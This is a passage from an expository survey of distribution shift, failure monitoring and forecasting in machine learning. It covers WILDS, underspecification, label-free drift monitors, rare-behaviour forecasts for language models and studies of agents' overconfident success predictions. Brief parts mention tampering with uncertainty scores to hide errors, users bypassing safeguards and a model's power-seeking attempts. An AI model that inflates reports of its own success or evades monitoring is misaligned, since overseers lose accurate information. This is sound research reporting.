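| Completing computer code | New code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |

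It is hard to tell how much of each gap the change caused. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed heads are harder to tell apart, so a model trained in Europe might do worse in North America simply because the North American images are more difficult. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on images from both regions and compared the two models on the same North American images. The first model scored 13.7 points lower because it had not been trained on images from that region.

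The tumour comparison lacks this control because its two figures come from different hospitals. For toxic comments, the comparison figure is the average over all comments, so the gap measures how unevenly the model performs. The model already performed unevenly on the training population, as the referral classifier did before the rural expansion.

Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to make models more robust. Two penalise a network for treating the settings differently. The third, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. On nine of the ten datasets, none of the methods brought a clear improvement. On the toxic comments dataset, the third method raised accuracy on the worst group from 56% to 70%, still far below the 92.2% average.

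### When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that the model with the best test score is often also the most accurate after the data change. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data.

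They converted both accuracies with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which expresses a percentage as a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one point is harder to achieve. On this scale the models fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 for 1,060 models trained on the original, and 98.4% for 162 models that classified satellite images. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of familiar training data moved it along the line but not off it.

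Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how such a line can arise. Two classes form bell-shaped clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The change multiplies the distance between the centres of the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also shifts the centres in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

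The random shift has little effect because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the one the classifier uses. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 90% accuracy falls to 81.5%, one with 95% to 87.5%, and one with 99% to 94.8%. All the models lose accuracy, but their ranking stays the same. The derivation assumes that the shift does not depend on the model, so the relation can break down if an adversary picks the direction after studying the model.

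This pattern is much tighter than the bound of Ben-David and colleagues implies. However, an operator can't use it alone to forecast accuracy after a change, because each change has its own line, and fitting that line requires labels from the new setting. The pattern also describes only accuracy, so a model could lie exactly on the line and still be badly overconfident.

Miller and colleagues also report cases where the pattern fails. When they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. The figure was 54% for models trained from scratch to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras, although the researchers list this dataset among their successes.

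The clearest failure was on the tumour images from *WILDS*. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the familiar hospitals, accuracy on images from the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The new images cannot have been too difficult, since some models classified them well, but accuracy on the familiar hospitals did not show which models would do so.

### The same test score, different behaviour

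D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain how models can score the same on one test but differently on another. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the familiar setting. Which of these models it produces then depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting values and other chance elements of training.

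The simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the average time D for which they remain infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D. If the data show a growth rate of 0.2 a day, they fit β = 0.3 with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 with D = 2 days equally well.

The two versions agree on every early observation, so early data cannot distinguish them. They differ in the largest share of the population infected at one time, which is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD. This share is about 30% for the first version and 4.5% for the second. Which version a fitting procedure returned would depend on where its search started.

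To look for this problem in practical systems, D'Amour and colleagues trained a model several times, changing little more than the random seed. They checked that the copies scored about equally on the ordinary test, then gave them stress tests, which probe behaviour the ordinary test leaves out. For photographs, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, and made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that another team had first trained on about 300 million images. The stress tests included ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

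| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | Standard deviation between copies | BiT accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images only weakly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. On ObjectNet, the copies had similar accuracy but made different mistakes. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 51% of the images, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same categories.

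The findings of D'Amour and colleagues are compatible with those of Miller and colleagues. Miller and colleagues fitted their lines to models whose ordinary accuracy differs widely, and over such a range the model with higher ordinary accuracy is usually also more accurate when the data change. D'Amour and colleagues compared models whose ordinary accuracy differed by less than a percentage point. Developers choosing between finished models often face differences this small.

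A change in data can also affect calibration, which is how closely a system's confidence matches its accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data, but markedly different calibration on a fifth type. The test on the fifth type used only 287 images, but the researchers found that the small sample was unlikely to explain the greater variation between copies. In a similar test of a system for skin conditions, chance could explain the variation on three of four skin types.

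Another experiment used hospital records from 703,782 patients to predict sudden kidney injury. Staff usually take routine blood samples in the morning and order extra ones at other times for patients they are worried about. The time of a test therefore helps predict risk, but it depends on hospital routine, which may differ elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The 15 models then performed worse, and their scores varied more. Two models that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times.

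Language models showed the same pattern. The researchers trained five copies of the 340-million-parameter version of BERT, an early language model, and adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. Scores on that task ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. They then checked whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

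Passing a test therefore shows that a model is one of many that would have passed. These models can behave differently once the data change, and the test does not show which of them the developer has. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test describes one particular trained model, so each retrained version of a system needs new stress tests, even if it matches the previous version on the usual test.

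Underspecification differs from a fault in the training data, which is likely to lead every well-trained copy of a model to the same shortcut. If doctors have drawn ink marks around suspicious moles, for example, a model that looks for ink will score well on the ordinary test, and removing that shortcut may reduce the score. With underspecification, the copies differ, and some already behave better without scoring lower on the test. In a preliminary experiment on the kidney data, a model trained without the recorded times did as well on the ordinary test as the original.

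### Larger models and broader training data

Scale has reduced some of the losses. BiT was about 10 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet and 26 points more accurate on ObjectNet. BiT copies disagreed with one another on 25% of ObjectNet images, compared with 51% for ResNet-50 copies. But results still depended on the random seed, and when image contrast was altered, the BiT copies varied more than the ResNet-50 copies. The BiT copies shared the same initial training, so the differences between them come only from the final stage. The BERT experiment varied the seed in both stages and found that the seed used in initial training also affected the results.

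Broad initial training helps more with some changes than with others. Miller and colleagues found that networks first trained on ImageNet were more accurate on satellite images from both familiar and new settings, but the line relating their accuracy in the two settings was the same as for other models. On wildlife photographs, they followed a different line. The researchers suggest that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which may help with new camera positions on the ground, whereas satellite images are always taken from above. On the tumour images, this training did not make accuracy at the new hospital more predictable. Randomly altering the training images reduced the spread between models but did not eliminate it.

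Confident errors also persist in newer image models. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested several networks, including vision transformers, which have replaced older designs in many uses. They measured how much better a model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones when combined with a second score. The improvement was largest on natural changes such as those in ObjectNet, where confidence alone worked least well. It also differed between two versions of the same vision transformer whose final training differed, so a model's design alone does not determine how informative its confidence is.

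The language experiments used BERT and smaller models, so their figures cannot be applied to current chatbots. Very large training sets also make such experiments harder to design. Miller and colleagues note that initial training on other data blurs the line between familiar and new, because that data may already include something like the "new" setting. When a model has been trained on much of the web, an experimenter may be unable to tell whether a good score reflects robustness or prior exposure. Splitting the data by date, as *WILDS* does with satellite images, avoids part of this problem if the test material did not exist when training ended.

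### The experimenters chose the change

*WILDS* includes only datasets on which standard models did substantially worse after the data changed. Koh and colleagues examined others but left them out because accuracy barely fell. These included object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations and the classification of reviews written at different times. The average drop in performance across the benchmark therefore overstates the drop to expect from changes in general.

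The benchmark also gives the models an advantage. Koh and colleagues used a separate labelled set that had undergone a similar change to choose training settings and decide when to stop training. For the tumour images, this set came from a hospital outside the training data. A developer who hasn't foreseen a change has no such data to tune on.

Most of these tests also do not cover concept shift, in which the correct label for the same input changes. Blurring a photograph of a dog does not change its correct label, and hospitals agree on what a tumour is. Product reviews come closer, because reviewers differ in what they mean by five stars. One reviewer in the *WILDS* data gave five stars to shoes whose colour "fades very quickly". But none of the tests includes a sudden change in definition, such as a health service changing overnight what counts as "urgent".

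The main limitation of these benchmarks is that they cover only changes that their designers imagined and had labels for. Within those limits, a benchmark can expose a previously unknown weakness, as happened with the unfamiliar retinal camera. Success on one change is also weak evidence of success on another. D'Amour and colleagues adapted their BERT copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then gave the resulting 100 models stress tests with spelling errors, added negations, numerical reasoning and other difficulties. A model's result on one test was usually a poor guide to its result on another, unless both tests were designed to probe the same weakness.

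## Experiments on detecting failures without correct answers

Operators of a deployed system often learn the correct answers late or never. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and a lender may wait months to see whether a borrower defaults. Engineers therefore watch for changes in the incoming data. But such changes correlate only weakly with drops in performance, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026).

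A change in a system's inputs, a drop in its accuracy, and an error in a particular answer are separate things to check for. The rural expansion changed the referral classifier's inputs and lowered its accuracy, while the wider definition of "urgent" lowered its accuracy without changing its inputs. Most answers were still right in both cases.

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if two sets of data came from the same distribution. Statisticians have good tests for a single number, such as a patient's age. But even a small CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and tests that use all of them at once tend to miss real differences.

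Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of reducing each input to a few numbers before testing. The most successful way was to use the outputs of a classifier already trained on the task:

1. Run the classifier on a sample of familiar inputs and a sample of new ones. With ten classes, each input produces ten probabilities.
2. For each class, compare the two samples' cumulative distributions, which give the share of inputs at or below each probability. The largest gap between them is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
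3. Convert each gap into a p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least that large if nothing has changed.
4. Raise an alarm if the smallest of the ten p-values is below 0.05/10 = 0.005.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would otherwise produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time, and the correction keeps that rate to at most 5%.

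Rabanser and colleagues tested the methods on altered images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They added noise, removed images of one class, or made small changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of the alterations, the share of images affected and the number of new images available, from 10 to 10,000. They also included unaltered images to check for false alarms. Testing the classifier's outputs worked well even when the change violated the label shift assumption used to justify the method mathematically.

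The method still assumes that a change in the inputs will change the outputs. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, because many different inputs produce the same output, but they suspect that such failures are very rare unless someone causes them deliberately. The referral classifier is an artificial example of how such a failure could happen. It gives every letter 95% confidence, so its outputs differ only in whether they favour "urgent" or "routine". If it marks the same share of rural and hospital letters as urgent, the rural expansion leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged while accuracy falls by 8 points.

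The opposite problem, an alarm about a harmless change, is more common. If rural practices stopped using the service, the inputs would change and accuracy would rise from 95% to 97%. Large samples also make trivial differences detectable. Suppose the rural share rises from 10% to 11%, which lowers accuracy by 0.2 points. A test at the 5% level comparing the origins of 10,000 letters from before the change with those of 10,000 from after it would detect the difference about 64% of the time.

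Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a change in inputs is harmful using only a few labels. Engineers train a second classifier to distinguish new inputs from familiar ones, and an expert labels the inputs that it most confidently identifies as new. If the deployed model gets many of these wrong, the change is probably harmful. But these are the most unusual of the new inputs, so the model may be much less accurate on them than on new inputs as a whole.

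### Estimating whether performance has fallen

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor called D3M that is meant to ignore harmless changes. It makes use of underspecification: models that fit the training data about equally well mostly agree on familiar inputs but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. D3M works in three stages:

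1. **Training.** For each input, the network's last layer produces a probability distribution over possible scores. Its average determines the model's answer, and random draws from it supply alternative answers.
2. **Calibration.** The developers take a random batch of familiar cases and draw 5,000 sets of alternative answers. They record the highest share of cases on which any one set disagrees with the model. They repeat this for 1,000 batches.
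3. **Monitoring.** The operator calculates the same figure for a batch of new cases. The monitor raises an alarm if the figure falls in the top 10% of the calibration values.

If nothing has changed, the false-alarm rate should be about 10%. Monitoring doesn't require labels or the original training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep on the device that runs the model.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three changes known to reduce accuracy. They applied the heart-disease model to patients from other hospitals, the CIFAR-10 model to a newly collected set of similar photographs, and the tumour model to data from the unfamiliar hospital in *WILDS*. The table gives the share of batches that triggered an alarm. For comparison, the last column gives the results of the test on classifier outputs that did best in Rabanser and colleagues' study.

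| Data | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | D3M, 200 cases | Output test, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 69% | 99% | 46% |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 40% | 74% | 99% | 12% |
| Tumour images | 89% | 99% | 100% | 87% |

Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, did about as well with 50 cases, but it needs the training data and has to adjust a network for each batch it checks.

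The D3M figures are probably better than an operator would achieve. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected these same failures, which nobody can do for a failure that has not yet happened. They also repeated training until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on new data of the familiar kind, and counted only those runs. An operator could apply that check before deployment, but results varied widely even among the runs that passed. For heart disease with 50 cases, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

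A larger experiment used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model built on records from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other methods. The researchers then trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85. Its performance fell clearly, and every method detected the problem, so D3M's advantage was that it raised fewer alarms when the change was harmless.

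Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of D3M, assuming that the correct answers have not changed and that the inputs have not changed too much. By the two-worlds argument, the wider definition of "urgent" would not change D3M's usual alarm rate of 10%.

The proof also shows that detection can fail when the correct answers stay the same. If the deployed model was poorly trained, alternative models may already disagree with it so much on familiar data that new data cannot raise the maximum disagreement. The detection rate then stays about as low as the false-alarm rate, however many new cases the operator collects.

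### Changed populations and faulty records

The same change in recorded data can have different causes. Leest and colleagues use the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will cancel, partly from how much they listen. Recorded listening might fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them will probably cancel. It might also fall because the software failed to match some listeners with their activity and entered zeros, which does not affect their risk of cancelling.

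Importance weighting works well when people really do listen less, but it treats an active listener whose listening is wrongly recorded as zero like someone who has stopped. Optimal transport, which matches new cases with old ones and carries over the old labels, suits a recording fault that leaves the outcome unchanged, but not a change in behaviour.

Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured how far each method's estimate was from the model's actual F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted cancellations that happened with the share of actual cancellations that the model predicted.

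| Cause of the change | Error if one assumes no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening records go missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

An estimate based on the wrong cause was worse than simply assuming that performance had stayed the same.

Their own method, counterfactual model testing, recreates current conditions on old cases that have labels. For example, if the system's logs show that age is missing from 60% of new records, engineers delete age from a random 60% of the old records and fill the gaps as the live system does. They then reweight the old cases to match the current population, using only variables the fault did not affect, run the model on the altered cases, and compare its answers with the known labels. Repeating the test without the fault shows how much a repair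 would help.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on 12 public datasets and three other prediction tasks: cancelled subscriptions, trip durations and loan defaults. The changes in population were real, but the researchers simulated the faults. When values went missing in the cancellation data, the method's estimate of accuracy was off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. The combined method usually had the smallest error, but when values went missing in the loan data, its estimate of F1 was slightly worse than assuming no change.

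In the main experiments, the researchers specified which faults had occurred when they ran the method. When they introduced four faults at once and specified only some of them, the error grew with the number left unspecified. The method also assumes that the variables used for reweighting still have the same relation to the other inputs and to the outcome.

The researchers also simulated 12 weeks of monitoring the cancellation model, with labels arriving after 37 days. In week 6, a fault damaged many customer profiles but had little effect on performance, so the number of damaged records was a poor guide to which repair was most urgent. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance. The fall was already in the original data and coincided with a near doubling of the cancellation rate, but the researchers did not establish its cause.

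### Judging a single answer

A system that performs well on average can still give a dangerous answer. The usual safeguard is to send low-confidence answers to a person, with confidence normally measured by the maximum softmax probability, the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class. This works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

Shin and Kim explain why the maximum probability leaves out useful information. Before choosing a class, a network converts an image into a list of numbers called features (768 of them in one vision transformer they tested). The maximum probability reduces these to a single number, and for any given image it responds to small changes in only one direction out of the 768. Two images can therefore have the same maximum probability even if one is much less typical of its predicted class.

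Their method, CANARY, adds a measure of typicality. It takes the features of training images that the network classified correctly and removes the 512 directions in which they vary most, because confidence already reflects most of what those directions show about differences between classes. For each new image, CANARY measures how far the remaining features are from those of the 100th-nearest training image in the predicted class. A large distance suggests that the image is unusual for that class.

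CANARY then turns the confidence and the distance into percentile scores, s_m and s_r, by comparing them with those of correctly classified validation images. Higher scores mean more confident and more typical. It combines them as

S = w × ln s_m + (1 − w) × ln s_r

where developers choose the weight w using ordinary validation images. With w = 0.8, an answer with s_m = 0.6 and s_r = 0.01 scores −1.33. A less confident but more typical answer, with s_m = 0.3 and s_r = 0.5, scores −1.10. CANARY therefore ranks the more confident answer as more likely to be wrong.

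Shin and Kim tested each of five networks on 77 sets of altered or unusual images. CANARY's AUROC was at least as high as that of the maximum probability in 379 of the 385 combinations of network and image set, and lower by at most 0.0002 in the rest. But the gains were small, with the average AUROC rising from 0.854 to 0.855 for the vision transformer and from 0.832 to 0.841 for the weakest of the three networks with detailed results. At an AUROC of 0.841, a randomly chosen wrong answer would still rank above a randomly chosen right one about 16% of the time. Some methods that used distance alone did no better than chance on the vision transformer.

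CANARY cannot detect an error when the input looks typical of the wrong class. For example, if a network's features capture little besides colour, an image of a white dog will have features similar to those of white cats and will look like a typical cat. Scores of this kind are also reliable only if nobody has tampered with the model. Rabanser's thesis shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny service while keeping its accuracy high.

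### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the health service runs a monitor once a day with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If nothing changes, it should expect about 18 false alarms a year, and the chance of a month without one is about 21%. The Bonferroni correction described earlier does not prevent this, because it corrects only for tests run on the same day.

If two harmful changes occur in a year and the monitor detects both, about 18 of its 20 alarms will be false. If a clinician investigates each alarm by labelling 100 letters, at three minutes a letter, they will spend 90 hours a year labelling 1,800 letters for false alarms.

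Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% reduces false alarms to about four a year, but the monitor then needs a larger change or more data to raise an alarm. Another option is to act only after alarms on two consecutive days. If the days were independent, two false alarms in a row would occur about once a year. But a harmless change, such as a new letter template, can trigger a two-sample test every day until someone resets the comparison data.

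Repeated false alarms can also lead staff to ignore real ones. Nguyen and colleagues mention this risk of "alert fatigue" and leave users to choose how many cases to collect before each test. Larger batches make the results less noisy, but the operator waits longer for each result.

The health service could instead use the 1,800 labels on a random sample of about five letters a day. In a month, the clinician would normally find about 8 errors, or about 20 after either the rural expansion or the new definition of "urgent". A monitor might detect the expansion within a day but would miss the new definition. Random checks are therefore a strong alternative when an expert can supply the correct answer immediately. They do not help the streaming service, which has to wait to see who cancels.

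### Searching for confident errors

Random checks are inefficient for finding rare errors, and checks that focus on low-confidence answers miss unknown unknowns, which are errors the model makes with high confidence. Some researchers therefore search for these errors directly.

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid workers to find cases that a model would get wrong, and paid more when the model was more confident in its wrong answer. For example, a worker who suspects that an animal classifier relies on colour has a reason to submit a picture of a white dog. Because workers can bring in new examples, they can find kinds of input that are missing from the developer's data. The researchers found that many of the confident errors were systematic and concentrated in particular blind spots.

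The challenge relies on workers to think of the relevant cases and on someone to judge the correct answers, so it will miss failures that workers have no reason to suspect or that only a specialist would recognise. It also cannot measure how often the model fails in use, because workers choose their submissions to fool it. If 40 of 100 submissions fool the model, that does not mean its error rate in use is 40%.

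Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the search for confident errors in data that an operator already has. Their method divides the cases into groups with similar features and model confidence. It then selects cases from different groups for an "oracle" to label. In practice, the oracle is a person who knows the correct answers. As labels arrive, the method samples more from groups that have produced many confident errors, while still sampling the others. It does not need access to the model's internals.

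The referral letters show why this can help. Among 1,000 letters in the original mix, a random sample of 100 would contain about 5 errors. A search that instead starts by labeling 20 hospital letters and 20 rural ones should find about 0.6 errors in the hospital letters and 4.6 in the rural ones. If it then uses the remaining 60 labels on rural letters, it should find about 14 more errors, for a total of about 19. This example assumes that the first 40 labels point to the right group, which small samples will not always do.

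The method depends on errors being clustered, as Lakkaraju and colleagues assume. If errors are scattered evenly, or if the groups do not match the model's weaknesses, the search has little advantage over random sampling. It also cannot find failures on kinds of input that the operator has not yet received.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines human and automated search. It derives readable rules that approximate how a model makes confident predictions, then asks workers to find exceptions. For the animal classifier, such a rule might be "white animals are cats". Workers no longer have to guess what the model has learned, but the rules may describe it inaccurately.

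### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model may answer billions of requests a day, while a safety test often contains only hundreds or thousands. The rule of three uses only the fact that no request in the test caused a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also uses how close each request came to causing one.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a harmless answer many times and a harmful one occasionally. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a request produces a particular unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

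Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability of the riskiest request among n requests. They measure the probability p for each test request and convert it into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the mathematics of very large or small observations, suggests that the highest scores often rise in a straight line as log n increases. The researchers therefore fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of requests expected in use.

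Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. From the riskiest 1 in 100 requests to the riskiest 1 in 1,000, the size of the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the straight line continues, it shrinks by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests.

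| Number of requests | Forecast for the riskiest request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

With only one answer to each of the 1,000 test requests, the developer would probably see no failure at all.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes these models.

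The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that is riskier than it seems.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger test sets gave better forecasts, and 86% of forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

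In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful text, or of a key word within it, because they could do so without generating thousands of answers. This is narrower than the probability of any harmful answer, since a model could give the same dangerous information in other words. The researchers extended the approach to answers that contained the key word anywhere, and applied it to other behaviours, such as a model's attempts to gain power.

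The forecast depends on the ten riskiest requests in the test, so a different sample can change it considerably. A small test may also miss the most extreme kinds of request, and then the straight line will not continue as expected. The method assumes that requests in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and it does not cover attackers who adapt their requests after seeing the model's answers.

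Jones and colleagues note that developers can make test requests more like those in deployment by collecting them from an early release to a small group of users. But those requests cannot reflect later changes. If users discover a new way to bypass a model's safeguards after its full release, a forecast based on the earlier requests will not account for it, however many requests were tested.

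## Experiments asking AI models to predict their own success

An operator can ask a language model how likely it is to succeed at a task, which is impossible with an ordinary classifier. If the answers were accurate, the operator could give the model only the tasks it was likely to finish and send the rest to a person. This would be most useful for agents, which work through long tasks by running commands and editing files, because a failed attempt can waste hours or do damage before anyone checks the result.

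Most of these experiments use programming tasks, because automatic tests can check whether the finished code works. The tasks are difficult but not designed to differ from the models' training data. The experiments therefore measure overconfidence on hard tasks, and only suggest that models would be similarly overconfident after a distribution shift.

### Predictions before and during a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. They told each model not to solve the task yet and warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". Separately, they had each model attempt every task. They turned off hidden reasoning because a model could use it to solve the task before giving its estimate.

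Despite the warning, every model overestimated its success rate. Most could still rank tasks better than chance, giving higher estimates to tasks they could solve. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to rank tasks better. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

In another experiment, each model acted as a contractor. It received nine offers in a row, each paying $1 for correct code and costing $1 for incorrect code. For each offer, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The model could see earlier offers and results, and the prompt included an instruction to learn from contracts it had accepted and failed.

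Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They ran 512 (2⁹) trials, one for every possible sequence of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks. Across these trials, half the contracts were solvable, so a model that accepted everything would break even on average. A model that predicted its results perfectly would earn an average of $4.50 per trial.

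Some models learned from their failures. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the offers, which is the ideal rate, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. But every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%, even though it could complete only half the contracts. The models that improved mainly accepted fewer contracts, and their ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones rose only slightly.

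Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions made sense given their estimates. Each model accepted contracts fairly consistently when its estimate was above some threshold, and its choices were close to those of a cautious decision-maker who believed the estimates. The poor results came from the inflated estimates, which made bad contracts look profitable.

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, an agent must fix a reported fault, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, per problem. After each call, they gave a new estimate of their chance of success. The researchers expected the estimates to improve as a model learned more about the problem.

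All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on problems they went on to solve, so at first they got better at ranking problems by their chance of solving them. Their confidence then also rose, more slowly, on problems they would fail, and their ranking became less accurate than at the start. Only four of the ten models ranked problems significantly better after finishing than after the first tool call. Models that could reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

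### Asking for bugs instead of confirmation

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a difficult benchmark whose solutions change an average of 107 lines of code. One agent attempted each problem, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it. The researchers asked for estimates before the work began, at three points during it, and after the first agent had proposed a fix. They also tried a version of the final review in which they told the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

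| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted after an ordinary review | Predicted after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

In one case, the proposed fix added one line to make a library website request an extra identifier for each book. The ordinary reviewer found the change plausible and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later step would still leave the identifier out of the results and gave the fix, which did fail, a 25% chance.

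Instructing the models to look for bugs lowered every model's average estimate that a fix would succeed. If a model is finding real faults, its estimates should fall mostly for failed fixes. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on successful fixes and 12 on failed ones, so the instruction made it more cautious without helping it recognise failures. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. These differences suggest that the instruction helped both models recognise failures, but neither difference is statistically significant.

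The discrimination figures are similarly uncertain. After an ordinary review, GPT-5.2-Codex had an AUROC of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.70) and Claude had 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67). Both intervals include 0.5, so neither result is clearly better than chance. All three models ranked problems slightly better before attempting them than after an ordinary review, perhaps because a plausible fix distracted the reviewer from the problem's difficulty. With only 100 problems, none of these differences is significant. The evidence for overconfidence is much stronger than the evidence about which kind of review ranks fixes best.

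Confidence usually fell during the work. The average estimate for Claude dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell about as much on problems the agent would solve as on those it would fail, so an operator can't assume that a fall in confidence means the work is going badly. Barkan and colleagues, by contrast, found that confidence rose in Claude Sonnet models. The two studies used different models and problems, and Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned an observer.

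Asking several models doesn't necessarily help either. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work began on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### Faulty tests in the benchmarks

These comparisons assume that the hidden tests accurately measure whether the code is correct. If a test rejects a good fix, a model that predicted success will look overconfident even though it was right.

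OpenAI audited both benchmarks in 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the reviewed problems, or about 82, which is about 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for fixes for bugs that the description left out.

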